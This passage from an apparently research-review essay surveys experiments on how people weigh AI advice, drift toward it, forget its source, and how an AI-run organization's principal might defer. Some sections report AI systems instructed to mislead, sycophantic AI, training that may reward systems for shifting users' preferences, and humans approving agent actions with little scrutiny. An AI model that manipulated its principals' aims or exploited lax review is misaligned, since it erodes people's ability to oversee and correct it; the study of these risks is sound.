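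Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in the assistants started high and fell with evidence of errors. Their fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83 percent of the people it disagreed with, and human advisers persuaded 50 percent. In the fifth, advisers who had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 90 percent if they were AI and 51 percent if they were human. Neither change was significant, but the comparison favors the first conversation because advisers argued for the truth more often then. In a fairer comparison, the AI's rate rose from 74 to 90 percent (p = 0.041), though the evidence was weaker in another analysis. A perfect record may therefore add to an AI's influence, but the AI had most of that influence before it had any record.

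Students with feedback could tell that the assistant was often wrong, but not why. They rated an assistant that had always been wrong about as likely to be making mistakes (5.7 on a seven-point scale) as to be following instructions to mislead them (5.9). The researchers had instructed it to mislead. The distinction matters because an adviser who makes honest mistakes errs in many directions, while one with its own aims may be reliable except when those aims are at stake.

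*Too good to be truthful* (Schottmüller, 2016) models a decision maker who repeatedly consults an adviser with somewhat different preferences and fires the adviser if they seem incompetent. As the adviser's reputation for competence improves, pushing their own agenda becomes more attractive, presumably because a single bad outcome is then less likely to get them fired. This theoretical result applies to advisers who care about keeping their position. It implies that a judge who trusts an adviser's forecasts because past ones came true shouldn't extend that trust to questions where the two want different things.

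### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Judges who never learn the right answer can still see whether an adviser agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung, in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people treat agreement as a clue to the adviser's accuracy and give it more weight when they feel sure of their own answer. Someone who is certain that one box contains more dots than another can conclude that an adviser who disagrees is probably unreliable, but someone who is guessing learns little from the disagreement.

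In their first experiment, the researchers had 46 people repeatedly judge which of two boxes contained more dots, say how sure they were, and hear the opinion of one of four virtual advisers before answering again. Each adviser appeared about 100 times. Two were right 80 percent of the time and two 60 percent, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71 percent of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups, and the researchers found no notable effects of time.

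Let a be the share of questions on which the judge is right and b the adviser's share. With two possible answers and independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

rate of agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A judge who is right 70 percent of the time agrees with the better advisers on 62 percent of questions and with the worse ones on 54 percent. If this judge treats agreement as accuracy, the judge will underrate both kinds of adviser but rank them correctly. A judge who only guesses (a = 0.5) agrees with every adviser half the time and can't tell better advisers from worse ones this way.

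The method fails when the adviser shares the judge's mistakes. In a second experiment, one adviser was right 60 percent of the time but agreed with participants' first answers 80 percent of the time, because it usually repeated their errors. Another was right 80 percent of the time but agreed only 60 percent of the time. Participants without feedback rated advisers who often agreed with them as more competent, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings. Accuracy did affect how far these participants moved towards the advice, but less than agreement did. Even participants with feedback gave somewhat more weight to advisers who often agreed with them.

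The third experiment used three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but at different times. One agreed mostly when participants were already confident. Without feedback, this adviser had the most influence, though its lead over one of the others could have been due to chance. With feedback, it tended to have the least, and people relied more on advisers who told them something they didn't already know. In computer simulations of larger groups, Pescetelli and Yeung found that people with the same bias came to trust mainly one another, but only without feedback.

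These results seem to contradict those of Jones and colleagues, whose students learned nothing about the assistant without feedback. The likely reason is that Jones and colleagues had the assistant agree with each student on exactly half of the first four questions and chose questions so that the student was wrong on half. This made agreement equally common with good and bad assistants. The students still said that the assistant that was always right had made fewer errors than the others, but in the fifth conversation they followed all three about equally.

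Outside the laboratory, AI models' agreement with users isn't held constant, and a model that usually endorses a person's plans would look accurate by this test. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. People generally preferred to ask close friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout. It seemed to come from feeling understood, not from becoming more certain, so accuracy may have little to do with it.

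An adviser's record can also mislead when the adviser influences the outcomes that make up the record. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, had 201 people play a game five times. Each time, they could take both of two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before the player chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In reality the prediction was the same every time, whatever the player did.

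For some players, the program always predicted that they would take both boxes. By the fifth round, 30.6 percent of them still took only the second box and got nothing. In an earlier experiment, where people played once and believed that chance filled the box, the figure was 15.3 percent. The program's influence therefore shrank with repeated failure but didn't disappear. Across all players, the program's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent over the five rounds because people changed their choices. Although the program made predictions and didn't give advice, a recommendation can also look right partly because people follow it.

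### Days and weeks with an AI model

The laboratory experiments last about an hour. Longer studies mostly measure what people say about AI, and the changes they find are small. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Their reported willingness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations a day, or about a third of one by the last day. Participants also came to see the model as more competent and felt closer to it.

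Repeated use may have caused the rise, but the study had no group that did not use AI. The topic changed every day, and about a tenth of those who started dropped out. If people who were losing interest were more likely to leave, the average among those who stayed would be too high. Some participants used a model that had information about them from a questionnaire or earlier conversations, but this didn't make closeness or perceived competence grow any faster. Akbulut and colleagues report that after five days, people in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. If that lasted, people would lose the second opinions that could expose a bad adviser.

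Other studies found no growth, or a decline. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up a five-week experiment from 2024 in which people used AI for social and emotional purposes. One of the two groups became more attached to the AI and more satisfied with it, but neither reported becoming more dependent. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who received AI advice on every question gradually engaged with it less, even when their own first answer was wrong, but they kept accepting advice from a system that sometimes withheld it. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and non-experts showed no such effect.

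Two studies comparing frequent and occasional AI users had different results. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who used generative AI more often outside the study relied more on its advice. But in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people switched answers 42 to 43 percent of the time however often they used AI. Neither comparison could show that use causes reliance, because people who like the advice will also use AI more.

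Deference could also grow because the judge gets worse at the task. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people's performance dropped sharply once they lost access to it, and they gave up more readily, particularly if they had used it to get answers directly. If a judge and an adviser start out equally accurate and the judge's error variance then doubles, the formula for the best weight on advice gives 0.67 instead of 0.5. The judge would be right to defer more, but only because the earlier help had made their own judgment less accurate.

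Advice can also have the opposite effect. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) found that judges made better first estimates on new questions after receiving advice. The judges always gave their own answer before seeing the adviser's, which may be why they learned from the advice.

### How constant deference could add up

None of these experiments gives people repeated advice on the same question and lets them carry each revised answer forward. The rest of this section therefore presents calculations rather than experimental results. They use the average WOA of 0.39 to work out where a person would end up under different assumptions.

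Suppose the adviser repeats the same recommendation and each revised view becomes the person's next starting point. The person moves 39 percent of the remaining distance toward the advice each time, so the gap shrinks to 61, 37, 23, 14 and 8 percent of its original size over five rounds. This is a simple case of a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, in which people repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of their own and other people's. The weight affects only how fast the person approaches the advice, so even someone who gave it a weight of 0.1 would eventually adopt it.

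The person may instead keep returning to the original view. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added this to DeGroot's model. Let s be the weight on the original view in every round and w the weight on the advice within the rest:

new view = s × original view + (1 − s) × [(1 − w) × current view + w × advice]

The view stops changing when the new view equals the current one, which happens at this share of the distance to the advice:

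share = (1 − s) × w / [s + (1 − s) × w]

With s = 0.2 and w = 0.39, the person settles about 61 percent of the way. With s = 0.4, it is 37 percent. (The pull of the original view also reduces the movement in the first round, to 31 percent. If w is large enough to make the first movement 39 percent, the person settles 66 percent of the way.)

The adviser may also change the recommendation. If it always recommends a value 10 units beyond the person's current position, the person moves 3.9 units every round indefinitely. The table shows how many units the person has moved from the original view when the recommendation starts 10 units away.

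| Recommendation | Weight on the original view | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 3.9 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Fixed | 20% | 3.1 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Always 10 beyond the current view | None | 3.9 | 7.8 | 11.7 | 15.6 | 19.5 | no limit |
| Always 10 beyond the current view | 20% | 3.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 15.6 |

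If the recommendation kept moving and the original view had no influence, the person would be 195 units from that view after 50 rounds without ever having made a large concession. WOA would be an ordinary 0.39 in each round, so the drift would show up only in a comparison with the original view. Giving that view a weight of just 20 percent in every round limits the total movement to 15.6 units.

Repeating a recommendation can also make the judge less accurate, because the judge counts the same evidence again. If the judge and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving the advice a weight of 0.39 in one round reduces the judge's mean squared error from 1 to 0.52. After five rounds at the same weight, the total weight on the advice is 0.92 and the error is back up to 0.85. If the adviser brings new evidence each round, the judge may be right to keep moving toward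 the advice.

These results depend on several assumptions, some better tested than others. The weight on advice does seem roughly constant when people get no feedback, since neither the dot judgments nor the AI conversations showed a clear trend. With feedback, a run of errors by the adviser lowers the weight, which would slow or stop the drift. The weight also depends on how far the advice is from a person's own view. People often ignore advice that is very close to their view, so they may stop short of a fixed recommendation. An adviser who always stays a moderate distance ahead avoids this problem.

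Using one average for everyone is also a strong assumption. If half of a group gives the advice a weight of 0.78 and the other half always ignores it, the average WOA is 0.39. The first half would adopt a fixed recommendation almost completely within a few rounds, while the others wouldn't move at all, so the average gap would never fall below half its original size.

The most important assumption is that a revised view becomes the next starting point, and the evidence for it is indirect. In the pilot of the apartment price experiment, people who repeatedly saw a simple model's predictions began making first guesses close to them. In the experiments with swapped answers, people favored whichever number they believed was their own, even when it was someone else's. If people come to remember a revised view as their original one, the weight they put on their own view no longer keeps them close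 to where they started.

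## Do people come to hold the advice they followed as their own view?

People often believe the advice they follow. When they write with an opinionated AI assistant, their opinions move towards the assistant's, and most of them don't notice. There is less evidence that people later mistake someone else's view for their own, and it comes mainly from experiments that secretly swapped people's answers. Few of the experiments on AI advice checked whether the change lasted beyond the session.

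### What a changed answer can mean

The judge in the photograph task who guessed 150 lb, saw advice of 163 lb and answered 155 has a WOA of 0.38. That judge may be going along with the adviser for now while privately still thinking 150 is more likely, which psychologists call compliance. Or the judge may think 155 is the better answer, which they call acceptance. A judge who accepts the answer may also forget, weeks later, that an adviser influenced it.

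WOA is the same in all three cases because it records only the first and second answers. Researchers need to ask further questions to tell the cases apart. The table shows how an idealized judge would answer those questions.

| What happened | WOA | Asked again in private a month later | Asked where the answer came from | After learning that the adviser was unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going along | 0.38 | 150 | The adviser | 150 |
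| Believing the advice | 0.38 | 155 | A guess, corrected by an adviser | Back towards 150 |
| Forgetting the source | 0.38 | 155 | An unaided guess | 155 |

The last column matters most in practice, because people who remember that an adviser changed their view can reverse the change if the adviser turns out to be bad, while people who have forgotten have no reason to reconsider.

Judges probably seldom follow advice they don't believe in most of the experiments described so far, since they answer in private and often earn money for accuracy. They gain nothing by giving a number they don't believe. Such compliance is more likely at work, where the adviser sees the decision, or when a person follows advice to share the blame for a mistake.

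### Confidence without movement

WOA also misses people who accept advice without changing their answer. If the adviser had guessed 150 lb too, the judge would have had no reason to revise the guess but good reason to feel surer of it. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, argue that researchers have defined advice-taking too narrowly by looking only at best guesses. They looked at the probabilities people gave to all the possible answers, and proposed a measure of influence that counts changes in confidence as well as in the best guess.

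When a high-quality adviser largely agreed with people, their best guesses barely changed and became hardly more accurate, but their confidence rose significantly. Schultze and colleagues similarly found that judges became more confident when advice was close to their own estimates. People therefore seem to take more advice than WOA suggests.

Some of this extra confidence is justified. If the judge and the adviser each have a typical error of 10 lb and their errors are independent, the average of their guesses has a typical error of about 7 lb. But people are usually overconfident to begin with, and Soll and colleagues found that agreeing advice can make this worse. Suppose the judge believes that both have a typical error of only 5 lb and that their errors are independent. If the adviser then gives the same number as the judge, the judge expects an error of only 3.5 lb. If their errors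 actually have a correlation of 0.5, the true figure falls only from 10 to 8.7 lb. The judge understated the error by a factor of 2 before the advice and almost 2.5 after it.

However, a rise in confidence doesn't always come from the advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* compared how sure people were before and after answering. Confidence rose most among people who could have asked an AI for advice but chose not to, perhaps because they found they could manage alone. People who saw the AI's advice became more confident in the AI, whether or not they had asked for the advice.

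### Giving up "I don't know"

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had to pick one of two answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let 3,132 people decline to answer. In each of five experiments, participants answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated film. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. (Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 were often right on all but the hardest question.)

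The table shows the share of questions on which people declined to answer. In the rows with stakes, they earned $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | People | How the advice arrived | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | On request, prerecorded | No | 44% | 3% |
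| 2 | 812 | On request, prerecorded | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | 812 | On request, prerecorded | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, prerecorded | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, prerecorded | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | 853 | Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The figures may be lower in experiment 2 because its extra question about confidence encouraged guessing. The researchers predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that this effect would be weaker when AI was available. But money raised the rate of declining by a few points at most when AI was available, and by a similar amount when it wasn't.

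The advice also replaced answers that people would have got right. In experiment 3 without stakes, people with no AI answered 28 percent of the questions correctly and 40 percent wrongly. With AI available, they answered 11 percent correctly and 87 percent wrongly. Of the 47 extra wrong answers per hundred questions, about 30 were on questions people would otherwise have left blank and 17 on questions they would have answered correctly.

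Under the payment rule, the average participant with stakes in experiment 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Stakes made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and when AI was available, their share of correct answers rose from 11 to 16 percent.

Participants seem to have believed the answers they gave. In experiment 2, when there were no stakes, their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it. When there were stakes, it was 38 without AI and 74 with it. Someone who followed the advice without believing it would have had little reason to report so much confidence.

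Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was wrong, but participants didn't know that. With these stakes, answering is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent, so a person who thought the AI was right 70 percent of the time should have followed it. The results show that people trusted the AI far too much on these questions, but not that they became more willing to give an answer they trusted no more than before. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether the cause is trust, the ease of giving an available answer, or fluent wording that stops people from noticing their own doubt. They also note that nobody has tested whether people decline to answer less often when the AI is usually right.

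WOA can't measure deference by someone who would have said "I don't know," because the formula requires an initial estimate. Such a person also has no earlier view to return to, so the AI's answer may become their only view.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, which was set up to produce text arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad. When participants paused, the program suggested a continuation that they could accept word by word.

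People who wrote with the assistant that favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had the same effect in the other direction. Laziness doesn't fully explain the effect, since participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help from the model and accepted only 11.5 percent whole. The effect also remained among people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

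In a survey after the writing, 45 percent of those who had used the assistant that favored social media said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Opinions shifted toward the assistant's view by 0.22 standard deviations with this assistant and 0.19 with the one critical of social media, less than half the effect on what people wrote (about 0.5). This suggests that people partly went along with the assistant without believing it and partly came to agree with it.

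Most participants didn't notice the assistant's slant. Among those whose views it contradicted, only 30 percent thought its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20 percent thought it had influenced them.

A larger study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first, found a similar effect with newer models. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing, some with suggestions in its favor from GPT-3.5. The opinions of people who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. That is about a quarter of the distance from the middle of the scale to either end.

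People who only read the same arguments as a list shifted less than people who saw them as suggestions while writing. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words. The second experiment, with 1,097 people and GPT-4, measured opinions on the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking weeks before the writing task. Opinions then moved towards the side the model's suggestions favoured, while the control group's didn't change. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards didn't reduce the shift.

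It is unclear why writing has this effect. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they wrote, infer their opinions from it, or simply have the assistant's arguments fresh in mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another route, in which participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they could consider. The study doesn't strictly establish causation, but it shows how people could sincerely endorse every sentence and still end up with a one-sided view.

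Open argument also changes people's opinions. In another experiment from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes and rated it again. AI systems moved opinions about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and elite debaters moved them 8 points further. Of the people who had opposed the proposal and talked to an AI, 48 percent ended up supporting it.

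The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Yaniv argues that people favor their own views partly because they can recall the reasons for them. If so, a conversation full of facts might give people new reasons that they later recall as their own. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask participants where their reasons came from.

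### How long the shift lasts

Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions only once, in the same session as the writing, and Williams-Ceci's study also covered only short-term effects. The best hint about how long such effects last comes from research in which people argued against their own side without an opinionated assistant. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), participants wrote or debated from their own perspective or the opposite one, and the researchers measured their attitudes immediately and again two to six weeks later.

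The change in people's ideological positions was smaller by the second measurement, though it hadn't disappeared. Their hostility towards the other side also fell, but that change lasted only among people who had debated from the opposite perspective. How well people argued didn't predict how much their attitudes changed, which suggests that preparing the arguments mattered more than performing them. However, the ideological changes were similar across all groups, including people who had argued their own side, so something other than arguing the opposite case may have caused part of them.

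### Mistaking another view for one's own

Jakesch and colleagues also found a sign that people misremember what they used to think. They asked participants at the end of the study what they had believed before taking part, because asking before the writing task might have made people stick to a stated position. These recollections differed by 14 percent of a standard deviation depending on which assistant people had used, compared with about 20 percent for current opinions. Many participants may therefore have thought they had always held something like their new view. They may also have answered the question about their past opinion to be consistent with their answer about their current one. The researchers treated the difference as a flaw in their measure and didn't investigate it.

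More direct evidence comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they were given something other than what they chose. In a 2014 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps. When they missed one, they often explained why they had preferred the face in their hand. When they later chose between the same pairs again, the swaps made them more likely to pick the face they had first rejected, and they also rated it as more attractive.

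The swap solves an old problem in research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. Someone who picks the same face twice may have preferred it from the start. Here, the later preference went against the person's first choice, so a stable preference can't explain it.

In a similar 2018 study of political opinions, Strandberg, Johansson and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers people had given on a questionnaire, and participants corrected only about half of these changes. When asked again later in the session, participants had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for the answer they supposedly held. A second experiment by the same team found the same pattern.

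These results need confirmation from other laboratories, since Johansson also co-wrote the life expectancy experiments in which judges favored whichever number they believed was their own. The results also depend on deceiving people about their past answers, whereas a judge who takes advice knows, at least at first, that it came from someone else. Choice blindness shows what could happen once judges forget this, but not how often or how quickly they forget.

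*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used a method closer to a judge-advisor experiment. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, first 150 times alone and then 300 times with a biased AI. Each time they worked with the AI, they answered, saw its answer and could change their own. They changed it about 33 percent of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3 percent of the time when it agreed. Interacting with the AI also made their first answers more biased. WOA would miss this change, as it would have in the apartment price pilot. Participants may have learned the AI's way of judging and trusted it, or they may no longer have known they were using it.

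No published judge-advisor experiment appears to separate these possibilities. To do so, an experiment would have to record a first estimate, randomize the advice, ask the same question again weeks later and ask people where their current answer came from. Without one, the claim that people forget a view came from an adviser rests on combining results from studies of faces, political questionnaires and writing assistants.

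### Who has to answer for it

Other people also judge whether a decision is one's own. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) collected advice written by people and by AI that encouraged either selfish or generous behavior. Decision makers read one of these texts, or none, and then acted selfishly or generously. Evaluators then judged how responsible the decision makers and their advisers were, and could pay to punish the decision makers.

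Evaluators hardly punished generous behavior. They punished selfish behavior less when people had received selfish advice than when they had received none, and more when they had ignored advice to be generous. So advice partly excuses the person who follows it. The hypothesis was that a human adviser would be a better excuse than an AI, since people see more intention behind human advice. Evaluators held selfish decision makers more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a person, but punished both groups about equally.

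Someone who follows an AI's advice may feel less responsible than other people think they are. Leib and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which people felt they shared responsibility as much with an AI adviser as with a human one. They also cite a study in which experienced managers preferred advice from people over algorithms when they wanted to share responsibility.

To use advice as an excuse, people also have to remember that it came from an adviser. A person who has come to see the recommendation as their own idea would defend it instead, as participants in the choice-blindness experiments defended choosing faces they had turned down.

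## What do the findings predict about a person who directs an AI-run organization?

Most of the conditions that raise deference in experiments also apply to the principal of an AI-run organization. But the principal also has power, which lowers deference, and nobody has tested all these conditions together. The experiments are therefore more useful for predicting which recommendations a principal will accept most readily than for predicting how many the principal will accept.

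One example is the director of a charitable foundation whose AI systems find projects, forecast their results and propose grants. The director thinks highly of the systems, seldom has an opinion about a project before the proposal arrives, and waits a year or more to learn how a grant turned out. The director consults the same systems every week and can refuse any proposal. The table shows how well the experiments cover this situation.

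| Condition | Effect in experiments | Strength of the evidence | Does it fit the director? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser seems highly capable | Raises WOA by 0.05 to 0.11 | Strong | Yes |
| Hard or uncertain question | Raises it | Good for questions of fact, mixed for matters of taste | Yes for forecasts, unclear for aims |
| No first opinion | People take the AI's answer instead of admitting they don't know | Large effect, but on film trivia | Yes, when the systems raise a matter first |
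| Little feedback | Deference stays high whatever the adviser's record | Good | Yes |
| Repeated consultation | No clear effect by itself | Weak, mostly from sessions of an hour | Yes, but over years |
| Powerful or expert judge | Lowers it | Good for power, thinner for expertise | Power yes, expertise only on some matters |
| Visible errors | Lower it | Good | Only if the director hears of them |
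| Question seems to need personal tailoring | Lowers preference for AI | Good for attitudes, thin for decisions | Partly, since the systems can learn the director's wishes |

The findings about power are the hardest to apply to a principal, because people in the experiments felt powerful in general, while a principal has power over the adviser. Tost and colleagues suggest that powerful people resist experts because expert advice challenges their standing. If so, a principal may resist advice from a system that acts as an assistant less than advice from a human expert.

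Senior people change their forecasts after consulting an AI. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) compared nearly 300 managers and executives who forecast Nvidia's share price and then consulted either colleagues or ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. A single share price can't show which adviser is better, because the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate if the price had risen enough.

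The director gets less feedback than most judges in laboratory experiments, partly because only funded projects have results. The director may find out that an approved project failed, but not that a rejected one would have succeeded. Researchers who study courts call a similar difficulty the selective labels problem. Nobody can learn whether a person in jail would have offended if released.

The director's own opinion is also less independent than a laboratory judge's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's recommendation as separate evidence even when it draws on the same information as their own view. For example, a director who reads the AI systems' briefing on malaria in March may think the systems' April proposal for a malaria grant confirms a view that in fact came from the briefing. In the model, when the overlap is large, the best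 results come from either the person or the AI deciding alone, never from the person deciding with AI assistance.

### Why the effects can't be added up

If the effects were added together, the director's predicted WOA would be 0.98, meaning the director would adopt almost all of the advice. This sum starts from the average of 0.37 for advisers with a neutral description. Describing the adviser as an expert added 0.11, and saying that an algorithm produced the advice added 0.15 in the photograph task. Difficult photographs of crowds added 0.15, and subjective or uncertain questions added 0.20.

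No experiment supports that figure. The expert and algorithm labels probably both work by making the adviser seem more accurate, so using both should add less than the sum of their effects. Hard questions and uncertain questions probably both work by making judges less sure of themselves, so their effects should overlap too. Some conditions may also cancel others. In one set of experiments, people who felt powerful gave experts no more weight than novices, so the 0.11 for expertise could be zero for the director. The figures also come from different tasks and versions of the WOA formula.

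Taken together, the findings can't show whether the director's WOA would be above or below the average. A safer prediction is that the director will probably defer more on technical forecasts whose results take a long time to appear than on matters they know at first hand, such as how a local partner has treated them.

### Facts, aims and the adviser's interests

In most of the experiments, participants answer factual questions, but a recommendation to a director usually also contains a judgment about aims. Suppose AI systems forecast that, for the same money, a clinic would treat 1,000 children and a school would graduate 400 pupils, and they recommend the clinic. If the systems forecast much better than the director, the director should accept both numbers almost unchanged.

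The recommendation also depends on how many treatments one graduation is worth. If it is worth two, the school's 400 graduations count as 800 treatments and the clinic is better. If it is worth three, they count as 1,200 and the school is better. A director who thinks a graduation is worth three treatments should accept both forecasts but reject the recommendation.

Unlike the forecasts, the exchange rate between treatments and graduations has no true value, so deferring on it can't make the director more accurate. The systems might still give a good reason to change it, for example that graduates' children are healthier. The director can judge that reason on its merits rather than accept their rate because their attendance forecasts came true.

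People defer on questions without a single right answer. The pension savers took on more or less risk depending on which recommendation they saw. This may be partly because they trusted the models' knowledge of investments, and the experiment can't separate that from a change in how much risk they wanted.

Some researchers doubt that people have fixed aims that an adviser could leave alone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction with AI systems, so a system can't simply match the preferences they already have. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) adds that users may adopt priorities that a system introduced and later experience them as their own. It still favors people and AI systems working out aims together over full automation, because the same process can help people find better aims. On this view, the influence is unavoidable,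 and the ethical question is how to govern it.

If the director had never compared treatments with graduations before the first proposal, asking for an initial estimate would partly create the view it was meant to measure. The first answer would still be worth recording, because if the director's answer later changed, the director could compare the two and decide which to endorse.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats interference with how people revise their goals as one way to lose control of an organization. This can happen without the AI seizing anything. The paper's examples include decisions to use military force that rely on AI recommendations.

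Laboratory advisers seldom benefit from changing the judge's aims, but an AI system's training may reward it for doing so. *The Boundaries of Automation* cites an argument by Carroll and colleagues that training methods that assume users' preferences are fixed may reward systems for shaping those preferences in ways the users wouldn't endorse. For example, if developers train a system on the director's approvals, it could earn approval either by fitting its proposals to the director's aims or by shifting those aims. People give less weight to advisers they suspect of misleading them, but the director may have no reason to suspect the system.

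In the laboratory, the experimenter also chooses the question. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the executive Tony Bader, describes recruiters, credit officers and procurement directors who approve decisions after an AI has ranked the options and filtered the evidence. Suppose 200 charities apply to the foundation and the systems show the director three of them. Even if the director ignored the systems' favorite and chose freely among the three, the systems would still have ruled out 197 applicants, and WOA would not measure that influence.

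### How often people approve AI proposals

Outside the laboratory, approval rates differ greatly depending on what people are approving. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic, the maker of this coding agent, reports that users approved 97 percent of requests to take a single action, such as running a command, but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. A principal may likewise look harder at a strategy than at the hundred small actions that carry it out. The plan figure may overstate refusal, though, since some users probably rejected a plan only to ask for a better version.

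Most single requests are probably routine, so a 97 percent approval rate could be appropriate. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing approval requests with automated checks by default, so it had a reason to emphasize how badly people reviewed them.

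Some users stop reviewing individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved all of Claude Code's actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that the share was over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Anthropic calls the increase a steady accumulation of trust. But people who found the agent unreliable probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the comparison may exaggerate how much individual users' trust grew.

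*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by following the same 400 reviewers over about seven months as they judged code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1 percent of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second half. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

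Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best, because people who had sensibly come to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the agents' developers updated all four main agents during the period. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, but that fits either explanation. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they can't tell habituation from a correct response to better agents.

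People can also accept an AI's work while rejecting its recommendation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied security analysts at a university who could ask an AI companion to investigate an alert and draft a report. Of the 108 reports they filed, 91 percent used at least some of the draft's text, but only 67 percent kept its verdict and 69 percent kept its recommended action. In the 34 reports that did not keep the action, the analysts recommended doing nothing, and they never added a stronger action than the companion had proposed.

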